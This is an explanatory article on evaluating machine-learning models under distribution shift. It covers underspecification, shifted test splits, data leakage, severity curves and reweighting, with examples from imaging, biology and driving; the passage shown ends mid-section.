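# Evaluating models under several kinds of distribution shift: test sets, readouts and weights

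## From one test split to a weighted sum over shifted distributions

Developers usually test a machine-learning model by setting aside some of the data before training, running the trained model on them, and reporting a single score. Evaluation under distribution shift adds tests, each on data that differ from the training data in a stated way, such as scans from another hospital or responses to a drug absent from the training data. Each model then has several scores, so anyone choosing between two models needs a rule for interpreting the scores together. In October 2025, a perspective article on AI models of living cells proposed one such rule, a weighted sum.

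### Loss, risk and distribution shift

For example, a food-delivery company wants to tell customers how many minutes their order will take. It has records of 50,000 summer orders from one city. It picks 10,000 of them at random as the held-out split and trains a model on the other 40,000, the training data. The model is tested on the held-out split, so it cannot score well by memorising answers.

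To score the model the company needs a loss, a number for how wrong a prediction is, with lower meaning better. The gap in minutes will do: if the app promises 30 minutes and the food arrives after 37, the loss is 7. The model's risk is its expected loss on a stated distribution, which here means the average gap over every order that the same city could produce in the same season. Nobody can observe all of those orders. The company therefore averages the loss over the held-out split and treats that average as an estimate of the risk:

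Risk on P: R_P(f) = E_{(x,y)∼P} [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Estimate from n held-out orders: (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Here f is the model, x the details of an order, y the true delivery time, ℓ the loss, P the distribution the orders come from, and E the expected value.

Suppose the estimated average gap is 4 minutes. That figure is good evidence about further summer orders in the same city, but no evidence about January, when the roads are icy, or about a second city with steeper streets. Such a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is tested or used on is a distribution shift. The average gap might rise to 9 minutes in January and stay at 4 in the second city. A larger held-out split would not reveal this, because it would still hold only summer orders from the first city.

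Even a slight shift can lower accuracy substantially. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for ImageNet, a large benchmark in which models name the object in a photograph. They used the same photo-hosting site and followed the original collection procedure as closely as they could, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The order of the models hardly changed. The best model on the old images came third on the new ones, and AlexNet, an early network, stayed in 64th place. A held-out score might misjudge both how well models perform and how they rank, but in this case only the level of performance was badly off. Someone who only wants to pick the better of two models could reasonably ask why a single split is not enough.

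### Equal held-out scores, unequal behaviour

A year later, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave one answer in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with nearly the same held-out risk. The held-out split gives the developer no grounds for preferring one of these models, so arbitrary details of the procedure determine which one it returns. This is a problem only if the models behave differently on other data.

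Their simplest illustration is an epidemic model with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, almost everyone is still susceptible and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early case counts equally well. But the standard formula for the epidemic's peak gives about 30% of the population infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the second. More data from the same early weeks would barely help distinguish the two.

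D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in working systems using stress tests, meaning evaluations on inputs designed to probe behaviour that the held-out split does not check. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. They also took 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier with much more prior training, and varied only the last stage of its training. They tested both groups on ImageNet-C, which applies artificial corruptions to the standard test images (here at the highest strength), and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The figures are mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

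| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracies of the ResNet-50 copies were spread about twenty times as widely on pixelated images as on the standard held-out images. A copy one standard deviation above the mean gets roughly 22% of the pixelated images right and a copy one below gets 17%, although the two have almost the same accuracy on the standard images. A copy's small advantage on the standard images did not predict its rank on the corrupted ones, and every confidence interval for those correlations included zero. The spread depends heavily on the type of shift, though. With altered brightness or on ObjectNet,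 the copies stayed close together, at least for ResNet-50.

In underspecification, models with good held-out scores fail differently from one another, so one of them may be sound and the developer has no way of knowing which. In a more familiar kind of failure, the models all fail together. Suppose doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious moles before photographing them. Every model with a good held-out score will learn that ink goes with cancer, because the ink helps on those photographs, and all of them will then fail on moles without ink. D'Amour and colleagues found signs of underspecification in a medical system too. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, though there were only 287 such images.

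Newer systems still show the effect. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used six different seeds to adapt a speech-recognition model built on a language model, keeping everything else the same. All six runs started from the same released weights, so the seed could affect only things like the order of the training recordings. On held-out recordings of the kind used in training, the share of wrongly transcribed words differed by 0.04 percentage points between the best and worst runs. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, the difference was 8.57 points. The run with the best held-out score did worst on Common Voice, so a developer choosing by held-out score would have picked the worst of the six models for those recordings.

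If two runs of one design can differ this much, a gap between single runs of two designs may be due to the seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations of medical-imaging comparisons to work out how much more evidence this variation makes necessary to claim that one model beats another.

### How often the held-out ranking survives

Still, there is substantial evidence that held-out scores are often a good guide to ranking. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted held-out accuracy against accuracy on shifted data. With suitably scaled axes, the points fell almost exactly on a line for many shifts. For satellite images from later years, a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation between models. When such a line holds and the models are reasonably far apart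 in accuracy, the model that does better on the held-out split also does better after the shift, so further tests are mainly useful for measuring how far accuracy falls.

But the linear relation between held-out and shifted accuracy does not always hold. In Camelyon17, where models look for tumour tissue on slides from several hospitals, models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each design over ten runs did not remove this variation. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations for some artificial corruptions, including random noise. Developers find out whether the relation holds by testing on shifted data, so it is hardly a reason to skip those tests.

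Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the line itself often results from pooling unlike cases. They trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across the whole fifth collection, the correlation between held-out and shifted accuracy was 0.86. They then searched for the subset of images on which that correlation was lowest. In a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the collection, it was −0.60, so models that did better on the familiar hospitals tended to do worse on these patients. Patients with certain conditions of the lung lining were more common in the subset than in the whole collection.

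To guard against finding a negative correlation merely because they had searched for one, Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on models they had not used in the search. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation was only 6% of the data. The reversal is therefore real in the X-ray case, but its extent varies a great deal between datasets.

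Adding one shifted test set to the held-out split may not be enough, because the result can depend on which set is chosen. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether the second follows from the first, and tested them on seven datasets besides the one used for training. The 30-billion-parameter version of OPT scored 96.1% on held-out examples from its training dataset, 86.0% on one shifted dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. A developer who tested only on the first shifted dataset would have called the model robust.

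They also asked whether models that do better than expected on one shifted set also do so on another. They tracked each model through training, subtracted the accuracy predicted by its held-out score from its accuracy on each shifted set, and correlated the residuals between sets. For some pairs of sets, the residuals were positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, with no pattern by model size or training set. The study covers only one task, so the results for particular pairs are only weak evidence. Still, a developer probably could not know in advance which single shifted set would represent the rest.

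### The aggregate risk

Several test sets produce several risks, and these are what the October 2025 proposal combines. The article concerns "virtual cells", models that predict the state of a cell from measurements of it and its response to drugs or genetic changes. Its formula for the aggregate risk is:

R(θ) = Σ_k α_k · E_{(x,c,a,y)∼P_k} [ L^(k)( φ(f_θ(x,c,a)), φ(y) ) ]

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. Suppose a laboratory gives a drug to liver cells. The input x is what the laboratory measured before treatment, such as how active each gene was. The context c is the site, protocol and donor population the data come from. The intervention a is the drug, including its dose and any drugs combined with it. The model is f, and its parameters θ are the numbers learned in training. The model's prediction is f_θ(x,c,a), perhaps the activity of thousands of genes after treatment,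 and y is what the laboratory observed.

The readout φ is a function that extracts the quantity a decision depends on from both the prediction and the observation. If the question is whether the drug reduces inflammation, φ might turn thousands of gene activities into one score for the genes involved in inflammation. The loss L^(k) then compares the two results. If the loss is the absolute difference, a predicted score of 0.8 and an observed score of 0.5 give a loss of 0.3. A different φ can rank the same models differently.

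P_k is a stress-test distribution, a collection of cases that differs from the training data in a stated way. The expectation E averages the loss over cases from P_k, which gives the model's risk on that distribution. The weight α_k sets how much that risk counts toward the total, and Σ_k adds the weighted risks. If the weights are non-negative and sum to one, R(θ) is a weighted average of the risks. In the article's proposal, the weights reflect the priorities of the end use. The losses need a common scale for the sum to be meaningful.

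In the article, k runs over four axes, or ways in which test data may differ from training data. The modality axis concerns the kind of measurement. For example, a model might have to predict which genes are active in a tissue slice from a stained image of it. The scale axis concerns the step between molecules, cells and tissues. Laboratories often separate cells from a tissue before measuring them, so a test on this axis could check whether a model can put the cells back in their right places. According to the article, methods for strict scoring on this axis are still developing.

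The context axis covers new sites, protocols and populations, such as a cancer cell line missing from the training data. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this case. Nine models' average overlap with the 50 most affected genes was 21% lower when the held-out cell lines were chosen to be unlike those in training than when they were chosen at random. The perturbation axis, which the article calls intervention, covers new drugs, doses, genes and combinations. For this axis, *VCBench* tests pairs of genetic changes that never appeared together in training. For the most strongly affected genes, the models predicted the wrong direction of change about 36% of the time if neither gene in the pair had appeared in training, and 23% if both had.

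R(θ) is a formula for reporting how finished models perform. The article gives a separate training objective, and a developer can compute R(θ) for a model trained in any way. The article does not test the formula by calculating R(θ) for competing models and checking whether the best-ranked one serves biologists or patients better. It does cite earlier work on tissue images to support the idea that the choice of readout can change how models rank, but whether the sum as a whole leads to better choices remains open.

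The formula also does not cover every kind of stress test. It fits tests that average a loss over a shifted dataset or over one subgroup of patients. D'Amour and colleagues describe another kind that changes a single input (a word in a sentence, for instance) and checks whether the output changes when it should not. That test compares two outputs, whereas L^(k) compares a prediction with an observation. Since each term is an average over P_k, the pooling that Salaudeen and colleagues object to can also recur within a single term. If P_k is "all patients at the new hospital", the average will still hide any group on which the better model does worse.

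A further difficulty lies in the index. The article uses k for an axis, of which there are four, and also for the distribution P_k. This works as long as each axis has exactly one test distribution. In practice the context axis may have several environments, meaning concrete sources of data such as three different laboratories, and the formula does not settle how they share the axis's weight. The obvious repair is a second layer of weights:

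R(θ) = Σ_k α_k Σ_e w_{k,e} R_{k,e}(θ)

Here R_{k,e} is the risk in environment e of axis k, and the inner weights w_{k,e} sum to one within each axis. A single laboratory's weight in the total is then α_k · w_{k,e}. The alternative is to treat every environment as a separate k and weight them all equally. The invented risks below, already on a common scale, show why this may cause problems.

| Test distribution | Model A | Model B |
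|---|---|---|
| Modality | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Scale | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Perturbation | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Context, laboratory 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Context, laboratory 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Context, laboratory 3 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Six equal weights | 0.350 | 0.392 |
| Four equal axes, laboratories equal within context | 0.425 | 0.413 |

Model A has the lower aggregate risk under six equal weights, but model B does when the four axes are weighted equally. The models and their risks are the same in both rows. Under six equal weights, the context axis takes half of the total only because three laboratories supplied data for it. If only one had, the axis would have taken a quarter. Anyone who publishes an aggregate risk therefore has to state both layers of weights, so that readers can tell whether the ranking reflects a judgement about what matters or just the number of datasets available.

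## Choosing the axes and splitting the data along them

Computing the aggregate risk requires a test distribution for every axis. One way to build one is to collect new data, for example from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. This is expensive, and the new data may differ from the old in unintended ways, such as label quality. A cheaper way is to split an existing dataset so that one kind of case appears only in the test set. For example, the food-delivery company could train its model on short trips and test it on long ones.

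### From an axis to a test set

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, describe a general procedure for such splits. They work on trajectory prediction, in which a model predicts where road users will move next so that a self-driving car can plan around them. The procedure uses two functions:

c: S → E

f: E → {seen, unseen}

S is the set of recorded driving scenarios. The characterisation function c turns each scenario into a description, often a single number, and E is the set of possible descriptions. The splitting function f uses the description to assign the scenario to the "seen" or "unseen" group. Developers train the model on most of the seen group and use the rest as validation data to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They test the model on the unseen group.

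So c determines the axis, and f determines which part of it to leave out of training. For the delivery company, c could be the length of a trip, and f could hold out the longest 15% of trips. The company would only have to change f to test on the shortest trips instead, but it would need a new c to test on restaurants that aren't in the training data.

Navarro and colleagues applied the procedure to about 45,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. They used 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and built three benchmarks.

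In BackgroundAgents, c counts the road users that human annotators judged irrelevant to what the self-driving car should do. The function f withholds the 15% of scenarios with the highest c for testing. Navarro and colleagues then delete the irrelevant road users from these scenarios, which ideally should not change a model's predictions. The test scenarios therefore differ from the training data in two ways, because they were more crowded to begin with and they have been edited. If errors rise, the benchmark alone cannot show which difference is responsible. Testing the same models on the unedited versions of these scenarios would help separate the two effects.

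EgoSafeShift gives each scenario a safety-relevance score, which is higher when the surrounding traffic makes the car's decisions harder. It puts the highest-scoring 15% of scenarios in the test set. Models therefore train mostly on uneventful driving and are tested on harder scenarios, such as those where several vehicles cross the car's intended path.

Road layouts have no obvious scale from low to high, so the third benchmark, Environments, is built differently. Here c converts each map into a network of connected points and summarises the network as a list of numbers. A clustering algorithm sorts these lists into ten groups, and f withholds the groups that are most uniform internally and most clearly separate from the rest. The withheld groups are mainly long, straight roads with few junctions, which are simpler than the roads in the training data. A basic model that uses only the car's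 own past movement had 5% less error in predicting the final position on these roads, but the same error rose by between 8% and 37% in the four full models. A shifted test set can therefore increase a model's error without containing harder cases.

Navarro and colleagues also ran a control with an ordinary random split. The figures below show how average errors across the five models changed from the validation data to the test set.

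| Split | Error in final position | Predicted paths that come too close to another road user |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.6% | −0.2% |
| BackgroundAgents | +21% | −22% |
| EgoSafeShift | +11% | +26% |
| Environments | +13% | −5% |

Given the control, the larger changes are unlikely to be just the usual gap between validation and test data. Deleting road users probably leaves fewer to collide with, so the fall in near-collisions on BackgroundAgents is less reassuring than it looks. Navarro and colleagues also summarize such results as scores for quality and stability.

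They trained each model once per benchmark and attribute all differences to the shift. This attribution is too strong, because D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of one network can vary a lot. A rise of 21% is far above the control, but the two smallest losses on Environments were 7.6% and 8.0%, and a different random seed might well reverse the order of those two models.

Re-splitting also does not fully match the formula for aggregate risk, which uses the same parameters θ in every term. Each benchmark withholds different scenarios, so developers have to train a new copy of the model for each one. Summing the risks of the three copies therefore evaluates the training procedure rather than any single model. To test one model on all three axes, Navarro and colleagues would have had to keep all three test sets out of its training data, which would have excluded roughly 40% of the scenarios.

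### Leakage

Withholding part of an axis is useful only if the test cases are new to the model in the way the evaluation is meant to test. Leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the test cases that the model would not have in real use. Near-duplicates are a common source. Suppose a regular customer orders from the same restaurant every Friday. A random split will put most of those orders in the training data and a few in the test set, and the model can do well on the test orders by memorising the customer's usual delivery time. The score is then a fair estimate of how the model will serve regular customers, but too optimistic for new ones.

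In biology the duplicates are often harder to spot. *Insights into Artificial Intelligence Virtual Cells* (Hu and Chen, 2025), which proposed the aggregate risk, warns about shared donors and chemical scaffolds. Thousands of cells may come from one donor and resemble one another for that reason alone. A scaffold is the core structure of a molecule, and chemists often make many variants of one scaffold, which tend to have similar properties. If a donor or scaffold appears on both sides of the split, a model may score well by recognising it.

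Developers can respond in two ways, as Ferrer Florensa, Almagro Armenteros and colleagues (2024), in *SpanSeq*, explain. They can keep one representative from each group of similar cases and discard the others, though this may leave too little data for training. Or they can keep everything and place each group entirely on one side of the split, which is similarity-aware splitting. SpanSeq does this for genes, proteins and whole genomes:

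1. It estimates the similarity of every pair of sequences from the short fragments they have in common.
2. It puts two sequences in the same cluster if their similarity is above a threshold. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go together, even if A and C have little in common. Otherwise a similar pair could end up on opposite sides.
3. It distributes whole clusters among the partitions so that the partitions are about equal in size.

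To measure the effect of leakage, Ferrer Florensa and colleagues redeveloped DeepLoc, a neural network that predicts a protein's location in a cell. They used SpanSeq to set aside about a sixth of their 19,171 proteins as a clean hold-out set, with no protein more than 30% similar to any of the others. They then split the remaining proteins in several ways and developed a version of DeepLoc on each split. The table gives the best validation scores from four training runs per split. The score measures the correlation between predicted and true locations, and 1 is perfect.

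| How the proteins were split | Best validation scores |
|---|---|
| Similar proteins deliberately spread across partitions | 0.72 to 0.75 |
| At random | 0.64 to 0.69 |
| With SpanSeq | 0.60 to 0.64 |

The versions from the first two rows had higher test scores, but they scored notably lower on the clean hold-out set than on their own test data. They also scored slightly lower there than the SpanSeq versions, though that difference was too small to support a conclusion. The SpanSeq versions' test and hold-out scores were almost equal. A random split therefore made DeepLoc look better than it was, even though the dataset had relatively few similar proteins.

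Leakage also made it harder to tell when to stop training. Developers often stop when the validation score starts to fall, because the model is then beginning to fit peculiarities of the training data. With SpanSeq, the validation score peaked between 67 and 186 passes through the data and then declined. With the random split, the validation data shared some of the training data's peculiarities, so the score never clearly declined, and one run reached its best score only after 780 passes.

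The right similarity threshold depends on the problem, and some datasets are too uniform to split strictly. Ferrer Florensa and colleagues also tested a model that predicts how RNA molecules fold, but the available sequences were so alike that SpanSeq could not separate them at any threshold below 70% similarity. They suspect that some leakage remained.

Chemists commonly use scaffold splits, which keep all molecules with the same scaffold on one side of the split. But the usual software treats a change of one atom in a ring as a new scaffold, so close relatives can still end up on both sides. *Chemical space separation* (Reimer, Do and Green, 2026) compares scaffold splits with random splits and with splits based on UMAP clustering, which chemists generally consider stricter than scaffold splits. On a dataset about how molecules interact with water, the typical error of Chemprop, a neural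 network for chemistry, was 1.23 with random splits, 1.83 with scaffold splits and 1.12 with UMAP splits, so the UMAP test was no harder than the random one.

Reimer and colleagues also report that performance differed significantly from the random split in only 5 of 34 combinations of model and dataset, for scaffold and UMAP splits alike. All the significant differences were for Chemprop, which they tried on eight datasets. The lack of significant differences for the simpler models is weak evidence that the splits are equally hard. If a simple model has one score for each of the five repetitions of a split, the lowest p-value the test can give is about 0.008, which becomes 0.27 after correction for 34 comparisons. One simple model's score fell from 0.86 to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing, and the difference was still not significant.

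It is better to measure the remaining similarity directly. *Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* (Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues, 2024) defines cross-split overlap as the proportion of test samples that share a relevant property with the training data. Reimer and colleagues use the same term for the average similarity between training and test molecules, taken over all pairs. By their measure, scaffold and UMAP splits did not differ significantly from random splits in three of eight datasets.

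But the average can miss the kind of similarity that causes leakage. Suppose a test molecule has a similarity of 0.95 to one training molecule and 0.10 to the other 999. Its average similarity is 0.101, and it would be 0.100 if the first training molecule were as dissimilar as the rest. Under the definition from Ektefaie and colleagues, the test molecule would count fully as overlapping. This may be why Chemprop's score on one of the three datasets fell from 0.92 to 0.77 with UMAP splits, although the average similarity hardly changed.

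Splitting the available data cannot remove leakage from a model's earlier training on other data. Ferrer Florensa and colleagues chose an old version of DeepLoc because the newer one builds on a model whose training data they could not control. Ektefaie and colleagues found that ESM2, a protein language model, generalised better on tasks whose data resembled its original training data. The rank correlation was 0.9, but across only five tasks.

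### From one score to a curve

Since overlap can range from none to complete, a single shifted test set measures performance at only one severity. Ektefaie and colleagues calculated the overlap for splits that researchers already use. In a benchmark on distantly related proteins, one official split had an overlap of 97% and another 71%, and the accuracy of two networks fell by 50% from the first to the second. In a dataset on how molecules bind to proteins, a split by date still had an overlap of 76%, so most of the later samples were similar to earlier ones.

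The SPECTRA framework produces a series of splits. It starts from a spectral property, a feature of the sequences that should affect how well a model generalises on the task. In datasets of different proteins, two sequences share the property if more than 30% of their aligned positions match. In datasets of mutants, two samples share it if they have at least one mutation in common.

SPECTRA represents each sample as a node in a graph and links any two that share the property. It goes through the samples in random order, keeps the first, and deletes each of its linked neighbours with probability s. It repeats this with the next remaining sample until none are left, then splits the kept samples into 80% training data and 20% test data. The spectral parameter, s, serves as the severity. At s = 0 SPECTRA deletes nothing, so the split is an ordinary random one. At s = 1 it deletes every linked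 neighbour, so no test sample shares the property with a training sample.

Ektefaie and colleagues raised s from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and made three splits at each step, which means training and testing each model 63 times. The spectral performance curve plots test performance against s. The area under it summarises the curve in one number:

AUSPC(f) = ∫₀¹ m_f(s) ds

Here m_f(s) is the test performance of model f when developers train and test it on splits with severity s.

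One of their tasks was to predict from genetic sequences whether tuberculosis bacteria resist the antibiotic rifampicin. They scored models by the probability of ranking a resistant sample above a susceptible one, so 0.5 is guessing. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, scored above 0.9 at s = 0 and about 0.5 at s = 1. The area under its curve of score against s was still 0.86, so the score must stay high over most of the range and drop steeply towards the end, which the area alone doesn't show.

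The drop matters because good results with logistic regression had supported the development of commercial resistance tests. A few common mutations cause most rifampicin resistance, but rarer ones are more frequent in some parts of the world, where the tests later misclassified large numbers of patients. Ektefaie and colleagues argue that a severity curve could have given a more realistic picture beforehand. That is plausible, though they drew the curve after the failures were known.

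Curves are also useful for comparing models, because they can cross. The accuracies below are invented.

| Severity s | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Area under the curve | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Model A is better on familiar cases and model B on unfamiliar ones. The areas under their accuracy curves are equal (with straight lines between the points), so they give no reason to prefer either model. The choice depends on how unfamiliar the cases will be in use. If the five severities, from lowest to highest, make up 50%, 30%, 10%, 10% and 0% of those cases, model A averages 0.895 accuracy and model B 0.824. If the percentages are reversed, model A averages 0.705 and model B 0.776.

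Fernández-Díaz, Hoang and colleagues (2025) build this step into their measure, AU-GOOD, in *A New Framework for Evaluating Model Out-of-Distribution Generalisation for the Biochemical Domain*. For each molecule the model will be used on, they find the highest similarity to any training molecule. The distribution of these values gives the weights for the points on the curve. In the two-layer version of the aggregate risk, these would be the inner weights w_{k,e}, with each severity level as an environment. A developer who later wants to use the models on a different collection of molecules only has to update these weights, without retraining anything.

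Fernández-Díaz and colleagues compared four models that predict whether a chemical causes mutations, intended for use on a library of known drugs. The nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from the most similar training molecules, did worse than the others on molecules unlike those in the training data. It still came second overall, scoring 0.89 to the best model's 0.90, because most drugs in the library resembled something in the training data.

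Two models can also perform similarly on a random split but differ as the distribution shift grows. *Controllable Sequence Editing for Biological and Clinical Trajectories* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a standard network with a modified version of it at forecasting laboratory results for intensive-care patients. The two performed about equally on a random split of the patients, but the modified version generalised better as the test patients became less similar to those in training.

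SPECTRA deletes more samples as the split becomes more severe, so its curves may drop at high severity partly because the model had less training data, a weakness that Reimer and colleagues also point out. The splitting method of Fernández-Díaz and colleagues avoids this by keeping every molecule. It links every pair of molecules whose similarity is above a threshold, sorts the molecules into connected groups, and fills the test set with the smallest groups until it is large enough. As a result, no test molecule is more similar to a training molecule than the threshold allows.

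Both approaches depend on how developers measure similarity. Fernández-Díaz and colleagues tried many measures on six datasets and found that no single one suited them all. They prefer measures that cover a wide range and for which performance rises steadily with similarity. On one dataset, performance hardly varied with any of the measures, and they left that dataset out of the model comparison. This is somewhat circular, because a model that generalised perfectly would have a flat curve, which under this procedure would count as evidence of a bad similarity measure. Checking the measure on several quite different models would reduce this risk.

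Hu and Chen propose treating the aggregate risk in the same way, but do not carry this out. Developers would vary both the similarity between training and test data and the coverage (which donors, doses or drug combinations the data include), then examine how R(θ) changes.

### Which axes to include

The first axes to consider are differences that developers already expect. If the delivery company plans to open in a second city in January, it should test for shifts in both city and season. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) likewise recommends matching shifted tests to the intended application.

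Rules of thumb about what counts as unfamiliar are less reliable. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues tested models on materials with unseen chemistry or unseen structural symmetries. They found that choosing such tests by rule of thumb led to biased conclusions about how well the models generalise and how much they gain from scale. Developers should therefore measure how far an axis's test set lies from the training data before giving that axis any weight. Mao and colleagues did something similar for cell lines by holding out lines unlike those in training.

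Past failures suggest further axes. After the trouble with the tuberculosis tests, an obvious one would be the region that a bacterial sample comes from. Unexplained variation in scores can also suggest an axis. At high severity, one network's scores for rifampicin resistance had a standard deviation of up to 0.10 between splits with the same s. Ektefaie and colleagues traced part of this variation to the positions of the mutations within a short region of one gene. The further the positions in the test set were from those in the training data, the worse the network did. ESM2, which takes in 512 positions at a time instead of 12, did not have this problem. The distance between mutations could be an axis of its own, which a single split at each severity would not have revealed.

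In practice, the choice of axes often depends on what data are available. Weather and time of day surely matter for driving, but datasets of recorded trajectories generally lack them, and ControlledShifts has no axis for either. Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their three axes do not cover every shift a self-driving car may meet. For virtual cells, Hu and Chen list several public datasets that already allow tests on new drugs and genetic changes, but scoring across biological scales is much less developed. If developers include only the axes that are easy to test, their aggregate risk will reflect what earlier researchers happened to record.

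More axes are not always better, because two of them may largely test the same thing and so give one weakness double weight. To check for this, Navarro and colleagues took each pair of test sets and divided the number of scenarios in both by the number in at least one. Environments had an overlap of 9% with each of the other two. Two independent random samples of 15% would overlap by about 8%, so Environments is almost unrelated to the others. BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift overlapped by only 1%, so the most crowded scenarios are seldom the most safety-relevant. High overlap would be a good reason to merge two axes, but low overlap does not prove that the models fail for different reasons.

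Leaving an axis out also affects the result. An omitted axis has a weight of zero, and because the weights sum to one, the remaining axes share the weight it would have had. Suppose the delivery company tests two models in January and in the second city, but not on restaurants new to the app. The invented figures are average errors in minutes.

| Test distribution | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
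| January | 5 | 6 |
| Second city | 4 | 5 |
| New restaurants | 12 | 7 |
| Equal weights, without new restaurants | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Equal weights, all three axes | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The company picks model A if it leaves out the third axis, but model B if it includes that axis. Even without data on new restaurants, the company can work out how much the omission could matter. If g is model A's lead on the measured axes and α is the weight the missing axis deserves, model A stays ahead as long as its disadvantage on the missing axis is smaller than g(1 − α)/α. With g = 1 minute and α = 1/3, the limit is 2 minutes. With α = 1/10 it is 9 minutes, and the company could be fairly comfortable choosing model A without the extra test.

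## Simulated, reweighted and combined shifts

Withholding part of an axis works only if the dataset contains cases from that part. A hospital about to replace its scanners has no labelled images from the new ones, and a clinic planning to order more blood tests has no records from after the change. Developers can simulate such shifts by reweighting the cases they have or generating new ones. They can also search a range of possible shifts for the most damaging one. Unlike re-splitting, these methods don't require retraining the model for each axis.

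### Reweighting the cases at hand

Suppose a hospital records heart signals with two devices. Device 1 is in the emergency department, where most patients are ill, and device 2 is in a screening clinic, where most are healthy. A model could learn to recognise the device and guess the diagnosis from it. To see how much this matters, the hospital wants to estimate the model's risk if the devices were swapped.

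Let p(y,u) be the observed share of cases with diagnosis y and device u, q(y,u) their share after the swap, and r(y,u) the model's average loss on them. The risk after the swap is:

R_q = Σ q(y,u) · r(y,u) = Σ p(y,u) · [q(y,u) / p(y,u)] · r(y,u)

The second form averages the losses over the observed cases after multiplying each loss by q/p. This ratio of target probability to observed probability is called the importance weight. Each case has its own importance weight, whereas α_k applies to a whole test distribution. The figures below are invented.

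| Diagnosis and device | Observed share | Target share | Importance weight | Error rate, model A | Error rate, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, device 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Ill, device 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Healthy, device 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Healthy, device 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| All cases, observed shares | | | | 0.12 | 0.15 |
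| All cases, target shares | | | | 0.33 | 0.15 |

Model A is better on the observed data and much worse after the swap. In both distributions half the patients are ill and half the recordings come from device 1, so only the association between diagnosis and device has changed.

Reweighting needs overlapping support: every kind of case in the target distribution must also occur in the observed data. If device 1 had never recorded a healthy patient, the observed share would be zero and the ratio undefined. Reweighting could not then estimate how the model performs on healthy patients recorded by device 1, and for the same reason it cannot simulate a third device. The cases within each cell must also be typical of those the model will be used on later. Healthy people in an emergency department often have chest pain, so they may not represent the healthy people whom device 1 would record in the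 clinic.

Large weights also make the estimate noisier. If the hospital has 1,000 recordings, the 200 in the two rare cells carry 80% of the total weight. The reweighted estimate is then about as precise as one from 308 unweighted recordings, by the usual approximation (Σw)²/Σw².

*PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reweighting to test models of brain and heart signals. It fits two simple classifiers to the output of an encoder, a trained network that turns a recording into a list of numbers. The exposed classifier learns from data in which the diagnosis is associated with how the signal was recorded, and the control classifier from data weighted to remove that association. Both are then tested on the same held-out recordings, weighted to keep, remove or reverse the association. Because the recordings and the overall share of each diagnosis and recording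 condition stay the same, a lower score cannot come from new patients or a higher rate of disease.

In the brain-signal experiment, every recording has three versions that differ only in the reference against which the voltages are measured. The table gives the results for one encoder on 185 held-out recordings. The score is the probability of ranking an abnormal recording above a normal one.

| Association between diagnosis and reference | Exposed classifier | Control classifier |
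|---|---|---|
| As in the exposed classifier's training data | 0.828 | 0.768 |
| None | 0.722 | 0.768 |
| Reversed | 0.599 | 0.768 |

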